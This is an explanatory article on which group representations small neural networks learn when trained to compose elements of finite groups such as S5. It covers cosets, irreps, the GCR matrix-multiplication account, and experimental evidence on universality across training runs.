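# Which group representations neural networks learn when trained on finite group composition

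## What is the task, and what are representations and cosets?

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the same set. In the group composition task, a neural network is given two elements x and y of a finite group G and must output their product xy. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability train networks on this task, then try to recover from the weights the method a network uses to reach its answers. The task suits this work because it is exactly defined, mathematicians know the structure of finite groups in detail, and a computer can run through every possible input.

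Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used the task to test whether networks trained in the same way learn the same internal mechanisms. They found that each network builds its weights from a few of the group's irreducible representations, which are ways of writing group elements as matrices, and that the representations used differ between training runs. Researchers have since disagreed about what the networks compute with them. Following that disagreement takes only a little group theory, and the symmetries of a triangle and the permutations of five items illustrate nearly all of it.

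### Groups

A group's multiplication rule must meet three conditions. It must be associative, meaning that (xy)z = x(yz) for all elements x, y and z. The group must contain an identity element e, with ex = xe = x for every x. Every element x must also have an inverse x⁻¹, with xx⁻¹ = x⁻¹x = e.

Addition modulo n is the most familiar finite group. Its elements are the numbers from 0 to n − 1, and the "product" of two numbers is the remainder when their sum is divided by n. For example, 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12, as on a clock face. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 5 modulo 12 is 7. Mathematicians call this the cyclic group of order n and write it Cₙ or ℤₙ. Swapping the two inputs doesn't change the answer, and groups with that property are called abelian.

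Order does matter when composing the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle. One can leave the triangle alone (e), rotate it by 120° (r) or 240° (r²), or flip it over one of three axes. The product xy means "do y first, then x", as in function composition. If s is one of the flips, the other two are rs and r²s. Flipping and then rotating (rs) gives a different result from rotating and then flipping (sr), which equals r²s. Each symmetry permutes the three corners, and each of the six possible permutations comes from exactly one symmetry, so this group is also the group of all permutations of three items, the symmetric group S₃.

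Most of the experiments use S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five items. Its multiplication table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, and no rule as simple as adding numbers produces them. Chughtai and colleagues gave another reason for the choice. By Cayley's theorem, every finite group is isomorphic to a subgroup of some symmetric group, so understanding composition in symmetric groups would in principle cover all finite groups.

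### Subgroups and cosets

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same rule. In S₃, the three rotations e, r and r² form a subgroup, since two rotations in a row make a rotation. In S₅, let σ(i) be the number to which the permutation σ sends i. The permutations with σ(5) = 5 form a subgroup, H₅, because doing two of them in a row still leaves 5 where it was. They shuffle the other four numbers freely, so H₅ has 24 elements and is a copy of S₄. The stabilizer of a point or vector is the subgroup of elements that leave it where it is, so H₅ is the stabilizer of 5. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) counted 156 subgroups of S₅ and searched through all of them in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*.

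Multiplying every element of a subgroup H by a fixed group element g on the left gives the left coset gH, and multiplying on the right gives the right coset Hg. Any two left cosets of H are either identical or disjoint, and each has as many elements as H, so the left cosets divide the group into pieces of equal size. The right cosets also do this, but usually with different pieces.

For H₅ the pieces have a plain meaning. In a product gh with h in H₅, h acts first and leaves 5 alone, and then g sends 5 wherever g sends it. A left coset of H₅ thus collects all the permutations that send 5 to one particular number. There are five such numbers, hence five left cosets of 24 permutations each. In a product hg, by contrast, g acts first, and whatever number g sends to 5 then stays at 5. A right coset of H₅ collects all the permutations that send one particular number to 5, and again there are five.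 (Anyone who turns to Stander and colleagues should know that they multiply permutations by rearranging positions in a list. This reverses the order of composition, so a left coset here corresponds to a right coset in their worked examples.)

H₁, the stabilizer of 1, has the same structure as H₅ and differs only in which item it fixes. The two subgroups are conjugate. In general, the conjugates of H are the subgroups gHg⁻¹, where g is any element of the group. If g sends 5 to 1, then gH₅g⁻¹ is H₁, because g⁻¹ carries 1 to 5, an element of H₅ leaves it there, and g carries it back to 1. Every left coset of H is also a right coset of a conjugate of H, because gH = (gHg⁻¹)g. In the example, the left coset gH₅ and the right coset H₁g are both the set of all permutations that send 5 to 1.

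A subgroup is normal if its left cosets are also its right cosets. Apart from S₅ itself and the subgroup containing only the identity, the only normal subgroup of S₅ is the alternating group A₅. It contains the 60 even permutations, which are products of an even number of swaps, and its other coset contains the 60 odd ones. When a subgroup is normal, the cosets of x and y determine the coset of xy. For example, an even permutation times an odd one is always odd. H₅ is not normal, and the left cosets of x and y are not enough to determine the left coset of xy. If x sends 5 to 3 and y sends 5 to 2, then xy sends 5 to x(2), which can be 1, 2, 4 or 5, so xy could be in any of four left cosets.

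### Representations, irreps and characters

A representation of dimension d gives every group element x an invertible d × d matrix ρ(x), in such a way that the matrices multiply as the elements do:

ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y).

It follows that ρ(e) is the identity matrix and ρ(x⁻¹) is the inverse of ρ(x). A representation turns the abstract group operation into matrix multiplication, which already makes up most of a neural network's computation.

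S₃ has a natural representation by the 3 × 3 matrices that reorder the coordinates of a vector. Every one of these matrices leaves the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so it maps the line through that vector to itself. Every one also preserves the sum of the coordinates, so it maps the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero to itself. The representation therefore splits into two smaller ones, one on the line and one on the plane. An irreducible representation, or irrep, cannot be split this way because there is no smaller subspace, other than the zero vector alone, that all the matrices map to itself. Every representation of a finite group splits into irreps, so in a suitable basis all its matrices have the same pattern of blocks along the diagonal, with one irrep in each block.

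On the line, every element of S₃ acts as the number 1. This is the trivial irrep, which every group has and which carries no information about the elements. On the plane, the six elements act as the triangle's own rotations and flips, written as 2 × 2 matrices. This is the two-dimensional irrep of S₃:

| Element | Matrix, row by row | Character |
|---|---|---|
| e | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 |
| r | (−1/2, −√3/2), (√3/2, −1/2) | −1 |
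| r² | (−1/2, √3/2), (−√3/2, −1/2) | −1 |
| s | (1, 0), (0, −1) | 0 |
| rs | (−1/2, √3/2), (√3/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| r²s | (−1/2, −√3/2), (−√3/2, 1/2) | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix of r by the matrix of s gives the matrix of rs, and multiplying them in the opposite order gives the matrix of r²s, matching how the triangle's symmetries compose. S₃ has one more irrep, the sign, which maps the even permutations (here the rotations) to 1 and the odd ones (the flips) to −1.

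The two-dimensional irrep is faithful, meaning that it assigns a different matrix to each element. The sign is not faithful, since it is the same for every rotation. From the sign of xy alone, a network could narrow its answer only to half of the group.

The last column of the table holds the character, written χ, which is the trace of the matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). At the identity the character equals the dimension d, and no element has a larger one. This is because some power of every group element is e, so the same power of its matrix is the identity matrix, and the d eigenvalues of the matrix are all complex numbers of size 1. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it can reach d only if every eigenvalue is 1, in which case the matrix is the identity matrix. For a faithful irrep this happens only at e. The elements x and gxg⁻¹ always have the same character, which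 is why the three flips agree in the table. The characters of different irreps are orthogonal, which means that multiplying two of them element by element and adding up the results over the whole group gives zero.

Over the complex numbers, the squares of the dimensions of all a group's irreps add up to the number of elements in the group. For S₃, the sum is 1² + 1² + 2² = 6.

The irreps of a cyclic group depend on whether the matrices are complex or real. Over the complex numbers, every irrep has dimension 1 and sends x to e^(2πikx/n) for some whole-number frequency k. But a network's weights are real, and Chughtai and colleagues work with real matrices. Over the real numbers, the frequencies k and n − k combine into one two-dimensional irrep, which represents x as a rotation of the plane through the angle 2πkx/n. Addition modulo 113 has 56 of these irreps, plus the trivial one. The choice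 between real and complex matrices doesn't matter for symmetric groups, because all their irreps can be written with real entries.

### The seven irreps of S₅

The irreps of the symmetric group Sₙ correspond to the partitions of n, the ways of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers. The number 5 has seven partitions, so S₅ has seven irreps. Stander and colleagues label the irreps by partition, and Chughtai and colleagues label them by name. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) labels them by dimension and a running number. The three systems correspond as follows.

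| Partition | Dimension | Name in Chughtai and colleagues | Label in Wu and colleagues | Character of a single swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5) | 1 | trivial | 1d-0 | 1 |
| (1,1,1,1,1) | 1 | sign | 1d-1 | −1 |
| (4,1) | 4 | standard | 4d-0 | 2 |
| (2,1,1,1) | 4 | standard-sign | 4d-1 | −2 |
| (3,2) | 5 | 5d-a or 5d-b | 5d-1 | 1 |
| (2,2,1) | 5 | 5d-a or 5d-b | 5d-0 | −1 |
| (3,1,1) | 6 | 6d | 6d-0 | 0 |

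The squares add up as they should: 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120.

Chughtai and colleagues don't explain how they construct 5d-a and 5d-b, and their description doesn't show which of the two partitions each name refers to. The labels of Wu and colleagues can be matched to partitions, because they pair 5d-0 with a particular subgroup of 20 elements that Stander and colleagues connect only with (2,2,1).

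The standard irrep arises in the same way as the two-dimensional irrep of S₃. The permutations reorder the five coordinates of a vector, and removing the trivial direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) leaves four dimensions. The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of items that stay in place, and removing the trivial direction subtracts 1. The character is therefore 5 − 1 = 4 for the identity, 3 − 1 = 2 for a single swap, and 0 − 1 = −1 for a permutation that moves every item.

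Multiplying each matrix of the standard irrep by the sign of its permutation negates the matrices of odd permutations and gives the standard-sign irrep, which is also four-dimensional. The two five-dimensional irreps are related in the same way, while multiplying the six-dimensional irrep by the sign gives the same irrep up to a change of basis. One of the five-dimensional irreps, (3,2), appears when S₅ permutes the ten unordered pairs of items instead of the items themselves. The resulting ten-dimensional representation splits into the trivial irrep, the standard irrep and (3,2), whose dimensions add up to 1 + 4 + 5 = 10.

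All five irreps of S₅ with more than one dimension are faithful, meaning that they send each of the 120 permutations to a different matrix. The elements that an irrep sends to the identity matrix always form a normal subgroup, and S₅ has so few normal subgroups that, for these five irreps, this subgroup can contain only the identity permutation. A network could therefore use any of the five to tell all the permutations apart.

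### Splitting a function into irreps

A trained network contains lists of numbers with one entry for each group element. Such a list is a function f on the group, and the group Fourier transform splits it into one part for each irrep. Stander and colleagues define the transform of f at an irrep ρ as a matrix,

f̂(ρ) = Σ f(g) ρ(g), summed over all g in G,

and recover the function from these matrices by

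f(g) = (1/|G|) Σ d_ρ · tr[ f̂(ρ) ρ(g⁻¹) ], summed over all irreps ρ,

where |G| is the number of elements in the group and d_ρ is the dimension of ρ. (Other authors put the factor 1/|G| in the first formula.) Each term of the second sum is itself a function on the group, the part of f that belongs to ρ. For S₅ the transform rearranges 120 numbers into blocks of 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36, and loses nothing. For addition modulo n it is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, with frequencies in place of irreps.

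For example, let f be the function on S₃ that is 1 at the identity e and 0 everywhere else. Its part in the trivial irrep is 1/6 on all six elements. Its part in the sign irrep is 1/6 on e and the rotations r and r², and −1/6 on the flips. Its part in the two-dimensional irrep is 2/3 at e, −1/3 at r and r², and 0 at the flips. The three parts sum to 1 at e and 0 at every other element. Reproducing f exactly takes all three irreps, but the two-dimensional part alone is already largest at e. A network that only has to give the right answer the highest score can therefore use fewer irreps than the group has.

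The parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of f, and we can calculate what percentage of a list of weights lies in each irrep. Random weights are spread across the irreps in proportion to block size. Chughtai and colleagues note that before training, an irrep of dimension d accounts for about d²/|G| of the embedding weights. On S₅ this is 13% for the standard irrep, 30% for 6d and less than 1% for the sign. Concentration well beyond these figures is a result of training.

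### The network

The network in the main experiments has one hidden layer. Each input is a one-hot vector, a list of 120 entries (for S₅) that are all 0 except for a 1 at the input element's position. The left input x and the right input y have separate embeddings, tables that turn each element into 256 numbers. A linear layer combines the resulting 512 numbers into one sum for each of 128 hidden neurons. A ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, and an unembedding layer turns the 128 results into 120 scores, called logits, one for each possible output. The network's answer is the element with the highest logit.

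Nothing nonlinear happens between the embeddings and the linear layer, so the two collapse into a single table. What matters about neuron i is then three functions on the group: w_l(x), which it adds for the left input; w_r(y), which it adds for the right input; and w_u(z), the weight with which its output counts towards candidate z. Wu and colleagues write the logit in this form:

f(z | x, y) = Σ w_u(z) · ReLU[ w_l(x) + w_r(y) ] + b(z), summed over the neurons.

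The sum inside the brackets is the neuron's pre-activation. The last term is a bias, a score for each candidate that does not depend on the inputs. Wu and colleagues also trained networks without this term and found them qualitatively similar. Chughtai and colleagues' network has no bias in its hidden layer, and adding one made little difference to their results.

All the explanations of these networks describe the pattern in this formula's three functions. For S₅, these functions have 360 values per neuron, or 46,080 in all. The ReLU is essential because it is the only place where the two inputs interact. Without it, the logit of z would be a term that depends on x plus a term that depends on y. The correct answer's logit, averaged over all pairs of inputs, would then equal the average logit of all candidates, so the correct answer could not always have the highest logit.

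Some experiments use a different design. Chughtai and colleagues repeated their analysis on a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models, with four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, keep the single hidden layer but square the pre-activation instead of applying a ReLU, which makes it possible to prove mathematically how training proceeds.

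### Training and grokking

The standard training setup comes from Chughtai and colleagues, who train on a random 40% of the multiplication table and test on the rest. For S₅, that means training on 5,760 of the 14,400 pairs and testing on 8,640. The loss is small when the network puts a high probability on the right product. Each weight update uses the whole training set, so an epoch (one pass through the data) is a single update, and a run on S₅ lasts 250,000 epochs. They use the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step, so weights stay large only if the loss keeps pushing them up. The network is bigger than the task requires. Smaller ones often failed to generalize, which the researchers attribute to optimization difficulties.

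Stander and colleagues copied this set-up for 128 runs on S₅. They added 100 runs on S₆, the 720 permutations of six items, with 256 hidden neurons and 50,000 epochs. Wu and colleagues kept the 128 neurons and still trained on 40% of the table, but switched to a related optimizer, Adam, with a higher learning rate and a much weaker weight decay. Their 100 networks needed only 25,000 epochs, and the researchers noticed no significant difference in the results. The disagreement between the accounts is therefore unlikely to come from the training settings. He and colleagues trained on the complete table, which left no pairs to test on.

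When these networks train on only part of the table, they show grokking. A network reaches perfect accuracy on the training pairs early but still fails on the pairs it has not seen. Much later, and rather suddenly, it gets those right too. Chughtai and colleagues saw this consistently on S₅ across 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

They followed one of these networks closely. In the first 2,000 epochs it memorized the training pairs, and the sum of its squared weights peaked. From then until about epoch 87,000, the loss on both training and test pairs hardly moved, but the weights shrank. The researchers also measured a general solution forming inside the network by testing, on their own, the parts of the hidden layer built on the irreps that the finished network uses. The test loss dropped between epochs 87,000 and 120,000, as the remains of the memorized solution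 disappeared. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which favours the general solution in the long run because it fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorization does.

The sudden improvement in test accuracy thus comes well after the network has begun to learn particular irreps. It can also come in stages. With a different seed, the test loss fell, levelled off while the network learned a five-dimensional irrep around epoch 100,000, and then fell again.

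## How would a network compose elements by multiplying matrices?

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a trained network finds xy by multiplying two matrices, ρ(x) and ρ(y), for each irrep ρ it has learned. They call this procedure "group composition via representations", or GCR. It generalizes an earlier account of how small transformers add numbers modulo 113.

### The GCR algorithm

For a single irrep ρ, the algorithm has three steps:

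1. Turn the inputs x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. Give each candidate output z the score χ(xyz⁻¹), which is the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹).

Steps 1 and 3 are easy for a network. Step 1 is a lookup, since the embeddings can store the entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y) for every group element. Step 3 needs only fixed weights, because the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹) is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(xy). The weights are the entries of ρ(z⁻¹), which the unembedding can store for every candidate z. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, and the network has only its ReLUs to combine them.

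The right answer always gets the highest score. If z = xy, then xyz⁻¹ is the identity element, and the score is χ(e) = d, the dimension of the irrep. No character value exceeds d. Chughtai and colleagues prove this with the eigenvalue argument given earlier for characters, but a second proof makes the scoring easier to picture. In a suitable basis, every matrix of the irrep is orthogonal, so its inverse is its transpose and the squares of its entries add up to d. (Changing the basis doesn't change any trace.) The score is then what one gets by multiplying ρ(xy) and ρ(z) entry by entry and adding up the results. Writing ‖A‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A, it follows that

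‖ρ(xy) − ρ(z)‖² = 2d − 2χ(xyz⁻¹).

Ranking the candidates by score therefore ranks them by how close their matrices are to ρ(xy). The score reaches d exactly when ρ(z) = ρ(xy). If the irrep is faithful, this happens only at z = xy. Otherwise, the right answer ties with every other element that has the same matrix.

In the group S₃, for example, suppose x is the rotation r and y is the flip s, so the right answer is rs. Each irrep's character at xyz⁻¹ gives each candidate z these scores.

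| Candidate z | xyz⁻¹ | Two-dimensional irrep | Sign irrep | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | rs | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| r | r²s | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| r² | s | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| s | r | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| rs | e | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| r²s | r² | −1 | 1 | 0 |

For any pair of inputs, the two-dimensional irrep gives the right answer a score of 2, two other candidates −1 and the remaining three 0, so the right answer leads by 2. The sign irrep alone leaves the right answer tied with two other candidates, but adding its scores to those of the two-dimensional irrep widens the lead to 3.

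A network can run the algorithm for several irreps side by side and add their scores. Each irrep's score is highest at z = xy, so the weighted sum is too, as long as every weight is positive.

### Modular addition as the cyclic case

For addition modulo n, the matrix ρ(x) at frequency k is a rotation through the angle ωx, where ω = 2πk/n. Its entries are cos ωx and ±sin ωx. Multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the familiar formulas for the sum of two angles:

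cos ω(x + y) = cos ωx cos ωy − sin ωx sin ωy,
sin ω(x + y) = sin ωx cos ωy + cos ωx sin ωy.

In step 3, the matrix of x + y − z is a rotation by ω(x + y − z), so its trace is 2cos(ω(x + y − z)). The trace is largest when z equals x + y modulo n.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had already found these formulas in a one-layer transformer, without using representation theory. They trained it on 30% of the sums modulo 113. Its later layers used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The unembedding used ten quantities from the hidden layer. These matched cos ω(x + y) and sin ω(x + y) at the five frequencies, which explained 93% to 98% of their variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines of ω(x + y − z) explained 95% of the variance of the logits. Replacing the real logits with this sum reduced the test loss from 2.4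 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

Because 113 is prime, each of these irreps is faithful, so one frequency would be enough in principle to identify the right answer. But the right answer would score only slightly higher than some other candidates. At frequency 14, a candidate that differs from the right answer by 8 scores 1.997, while the right answer scores 2. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −1.98. Adding the scores from several frequencies therefore widens the gap between the right answer and such candidates.

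### The sign circuit

The sign irrep is the one case in which Chughtai and colleagues could read the multiplication directly from the neurons. Let s and t be the signs of x and y, each 1 or −1. The sign of the product xy is st. In their main network, trained on S₅, seven neurons handle the sign, and each is a positive multiple of one of four functions:

ReLU(s + t), ReLU(−s − t), ReLU(s − t), ReLU(t − s).

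For any number u, ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u|. The first two functions therefore add up to |s + t| and the last two to |s − t|. Their difference gives the product:

|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st.

There are only two cases to check.

| Inputs | \|s + t\| | \|s − t\| | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign (st = 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Opposite signs (st = −1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The paper's appendix mistakenly prints this identity with plus signs between all four neurons, but the last column shows that their sum is 2 for every input. The error doesn't affect the paper's explanation of the network, because the unembedding does the subtraction. According to the appendix, the output weights are proportional to the sign of z for the first two types of neuron and to minus the sign of z for the last two. Their weighted sum is proportional to st times the sign of z, which is the sign irrep's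 character at xyz⁻¹.

This arrangement needs at least four neurons, and Chughtai and colleagues often found exactly four. They think the seven in the main network form two sets of four that share one neuron. Wu and colleagues describe a version with only two neurons. It works because |s + t| is always 2 − |s − t|, so st equals 1 − |s − t|, and the output bias can supply the constant.

A single sign neuron also shows what a ReLU does to its inputs. For signs s and t,

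ReLU(s + t) = ½(1 + s + t + st).

Apart from the constant, the neuron contains the sign of x, the sign of y and the sign of xy in equal amounts. This agrees with Chughtai and colleagues' measurement that each of the three accounts for 33.3% of the variance of the sign neurons. The separate terms s and t cancel when the unembedding combines the four types of neuron, leaving only their product.

### Evidence from the main S₅ network

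The key representations of the main network are the sign and standard irreps, with dimensions 1 and 4. If the network uses the GCR algorithm, its embeddings should contain only the 1² + 4² = 17 entries of these matrices. Chughtai and colleagues found that the embeddings have rank 17, out of a possible 120. The standard irrep accounts for 93% of each embedding and the sign for 7%. The unembedding is slightly less clean, with 84.5% in the standard irrep, 9.6% in the sign and 6% in neither.

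The hidden neurons divide in the same way. Of the 128 neurons, 7 are sign neurons, 119 are standard neurons, and 2 are never active. No neuron mixes the two irreps. For the standard neurons, however, the entries of ρ(xy) make up only a small part of the output:

| Neurons | ρ(x) | ρ(y) | ρ(xy) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

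ρ(x) and ρ(y) should account for a large share of the variance, even though the whole algorithm depends on the product term, which accounts for only 11.3%. A ReLU can be written as ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2. If u is the sum of a term in x and a term in y, u/2 only passes on those separate terms, so any product has to come from |u|/2. For a pre-activation with a bell-shaped distribution around zero, u/2 would account for about 73% of the neuron's variance, which is close to the 77% that ρ(x) and ρ(y) together account for in the standard neurons. The 12.1% in the last column is more notable, because it is as large as the product term's share. Chughtai and colleagues suppose that it is a by-product of multiplying with a single layer of ReLUs.

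They also isolated the part of the hidden layer that lies in the space spanned by the entries of ρ(xy). After a change of basis, this part reproduced the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard irrep with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. This test is less demanding than the small error suggests, because the isolated part can contain only linear combinations of the 16 matrix entries. A close match therefore mainly shows that all 16 are present and can be separated.

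The researchers compared the network's logits for all 120³ combinations of x, y and z with the characters χ(xyz⁻¹). The cosine similarity was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign, and zero for every other irrep. Because the characters of different irreps are orthogonal, the squares of these figures can be added, and together the two characters explain 84.8% of the variance of the logits. Keeping only this part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%, and removing the rest left the loss unchanged.

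Further evidence comes from ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss again. The unaltered network had a loss of 2.38 × 10⁻⁶, whereas giving all 120 candidates the same probability would produce a loss of 4.79.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Hidden layer: remove ρ(xy) for the standard irrep | 7.55 |
| Hidden layer: remove ρ(xy) for the sign irrep | 0.0009 |
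| Hidden layer: remove ρ(x) and ρ(y) | no change |
| Hidden layer: replace neurons by exact entries of ρ(xy) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logits: remove the standard character | 7.23 |
| Logits: remove the sign character | 0.0006 |
| Logits: remove both characters | 7.60 |

Removing the standard irrep ruins the network's performance, while removing the sign irrep still leaves a fairly low loss. The characters explain the difference. On S₅, the standard irrep gives the right answer a score of 4. The closest wrong candidates, with a score of 2, are the ten permutations that differ from the right answer by a single swap. All ten have the opposite sign, so the sign irrep lowers their scores. The network can rank the right answer first without the sign irrep, but including it raises the probability the network gives that answer.

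These experiments are good evidence that the hidden layer contains functions of xy drawn from the two key irreps, and that the network's answers depend on them. They are weaker evidence that the network multiplies matrices, because any function of xy that lies in the standard irrep is a linear combination of the entries of ρ(xy), however it was computed. Stander and colleagues, who attribute such results to cosets, found no evidence of matrix multiplication for any irrep except the sign.

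### How could ReLUs multiply matrices?

For irreps above one dimension, Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how the neurons carry out step 2. They expected the method to resemble the sign circuit, and they gave an example of how it might. If a and b are each −1, 0 or 1, then four ReLUs are enough to multiply them:

ab = ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(−a − b − 1) − ReLU(a − b − 1) − ReLU(−a + b − 1).

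The identity is correct, and in a suitable basis most entries of their matrices take these three values. But the main network probably doesn't use this method. Each ReLU needs a constant of −1, while the hidden layer has no bias and the embeddings contain almost nothing besides the two key irreps. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way would also take 64 products of entries, or 256 neurons at four per product, and the network has only 119 standard neurons.

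Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the network would use a more efficient method than multiplying entry by entry, such as Strassen's, which needs fewer multiplications because it first adds entries together. Strassen's method takes 49 products for 4 × 4 matrices, which would still require 196 neurons at four per product. The sums it multiplies can also fall outside the three values for which the identity holds. Wu and colleagues object that the GCR account leaves the ReLU computation "as a black box" and so doesn't fully explain the algorithm. Their solution depends on which mixtures of matrix entries each neuron uses.

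Other researchers have since explained the multiplication in neighbouring cases. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add modulo 59 and give both inputs equal, fixed attention. In these networks a typical neuron receives a sum of two waves with the same phase φ, and the sum can be rewritten as a product:

cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ).

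The second factor already depends on x + y, but at half the required frequency. Applying a ReLU to a wave creates additional waves, including one at twice the frequency. The output weights of each neuron follow cos(ωz + 2φ), and the phases φ are spread almost evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral over φ:

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωz + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(x + y − z)).

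The right-hand side is the character of the GCR algorithm, up to a constant factor. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle in an approximation of the integral. The u/2 half of the ReLU integrates to zero, so only the |u|/2 half contributes, as in the sign circuit. The remaining factor, |cos(ω(x − y)/2)|, doesn't depend on z, so it can't change which candidate scores highest at that frequency. But it can make the scores very small, and the networks compensate with a second set of frequencies, each double one of the main ones. Yip and colleagues checked their account on another 150 transformers. It explains how ReLUs can compose rotations of a plane, which is all that cyclic groups require, but it doesn't cover the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard irrep.

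Squaring the pre-activation instead of applying a ReLU makes the problem easier, since (p + q)² contains the product 2pq. He and colleagues proved that each neuron in such a network ends up using a single number from each matrix. In a simplified real-valued notation, these numbers are p = aᵀρ(x)b for the left input and q = bᵀρ(y)c for the right, where a, b and c are vectors. Sharing b makes matrix multiplication possible, because if the directions of b are spread evenly across neurons, the products pq add up to a multiple of aᵀρ(x)ρ(y)c = aᵀρ(xy)c. The squares p² and q² each depend on only one input, and other neurons have to cancel them.

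*Learning words in groups* (2025) supports the guess about Strassen. The paper treats the task as learning a tensor, a three-way table of numbers. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of separate products needed to build it. The paper shows that training can find low-rank solutions in a simplified model that behaves similarly to the real networks, and that for ordinary group multiplication these solutions amount to efficient matrix multiplication in Strassen's sense. This and the result for squared activations make it plausible that a hidden layer can multiply representation matrices, but neither result identifies what the ReLU neurons in the main S₅ network compute.

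### How much of the logits do characters explain?

If a network uses the GCR algorithm, its logits should be sums of characters. Characters explain 84.8% of the main network's logit variance, which is unusually high for a non-abelian group. Chughtai and colleagues trained the one-hidden-layer network four times on each of seven groups, including the dihedral groups D₅₉ and D₆₁, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. The characters of each network's key representations explained the following shares of its logit variance.

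| Group | Lowest of four runs | Highest of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ | 92.7% | 98.1% |
| C₁₁₈ | 96.8% | 98.3% |
| D₅₉ | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| D₆₁ | 50.3% | 55.0% |
| S₅ | 39.1% | 84.8% |
| S₆ | 34.5% | 64.2% |
| A₅ | 43.9% | 51.4% |

Characters explain between 34% and 65% of the logit variance in seven of the eight runs on S₅ and S₆, and more in the other. Networks learn different irreps from run to run, but that can't fully account for the low percentages. Two of the S₅ runs learned the same pair, sign and standard, yet characters explain 84.8% of the variance in one and 59.3% in the other. The second network has the slightly lower test loss, so poorly explained logits don't mean that a network performs badly.

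Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the architecture and don't regard it as evidence against their algorithm. They think ReLUs can only approximate the product of ρ(x) and ρ(y), and leave large amounts of ρ(x) and ρ(y) in the hidden layer. These leftovers aren't orthogonal to the directions that hold ρ(xy), so the unembedding picks up some of them when it extracts ρ(xy), which adds terms that aren't characters to the logits. They suspect that cyclic groups avoid this problem because the ordinary Fourier transform has orthogonality properties that irreps in general lack.

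Some of their measurements fit this explanation. In all eight runs on S₅ and S₆, keeping only the ρ(xy) part of the hidden layer reduced the loss to less than a quarter of its original value, so the networks evidently don't need the remainder to get the right answers. But the algorithm doesn't predict this remainder, which makes up about half of the logit variance on most of the non-abelian groups. Calling it an approximation error would be more convincing if the GCR account described the approximation, which it doesn't do for irreps above one dimension.

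## Which representations do networks learn, and how much does this vary between runs?

One faithful irrep is enough to compose permutations correctly, and S₅ has five, so the task doesn't determine which irreps a network will use. Chughtai and colleagues trained about a hundred networks to see how much the learned irreps vary between runs.

### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues' experiments test the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. Here a feature is an irrep, and a circuit is the set of weights that computes with it. They distinguish strong universality, in which all similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which each network learns a somewhat arbitrary selection from one common family.

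Reverse-engineering is slow, so researchers often do it once, on a small model, and hope that the findings carry over. Chughtai and colleagues mention a well-known study of how language models identify the indirect object of a sentence, which examined only GPT-2 small. One such study could be enough if strong universality holds, but under weak universality it shows only some of the features that networks can learn. Their own main network uses the sign and standard irreps, so studying it can't show how networks use the other four non-trivial irreps of S₅. They suggest that researchers examine many networks and build a "periodic table" of the features that can occur. If universality failed altogether, they think the field should turn to automated tools that work directly on the large models people care about.

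### Fifty networks on S₅

The largest sample consists of 50 one-hidden-layer networks trained on S₅ that differ only in their random seed. For each network, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the logits and each irrep's character, and they called an irrep "key" if this exceeded 0.005. This threshold is very low, corresponding to 0.0025% of the variance of the logits, so a key irrep may dominate a network's output or contribute very little to it.

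The networks learned the sign and standard representations most often. They learned standard-sign, 5d-a and 5d-b less often, at about equal rates, and none learned 6d. Networks most often had two key irreps, typically sign and standard, but some had more.

Networks trained on S₅ commonly learned five-dimensional irreps, and they learned standard clearly more often than standard-sign, although both have four dimensions. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn nothing larger than the smallest faithful irreps, which are four-dimensional, and to choose arbitrarily between standard and standard-sign or learn both. Wu and colleagues connect how often networks learn each irrep with the number of neurons its circuit requires.

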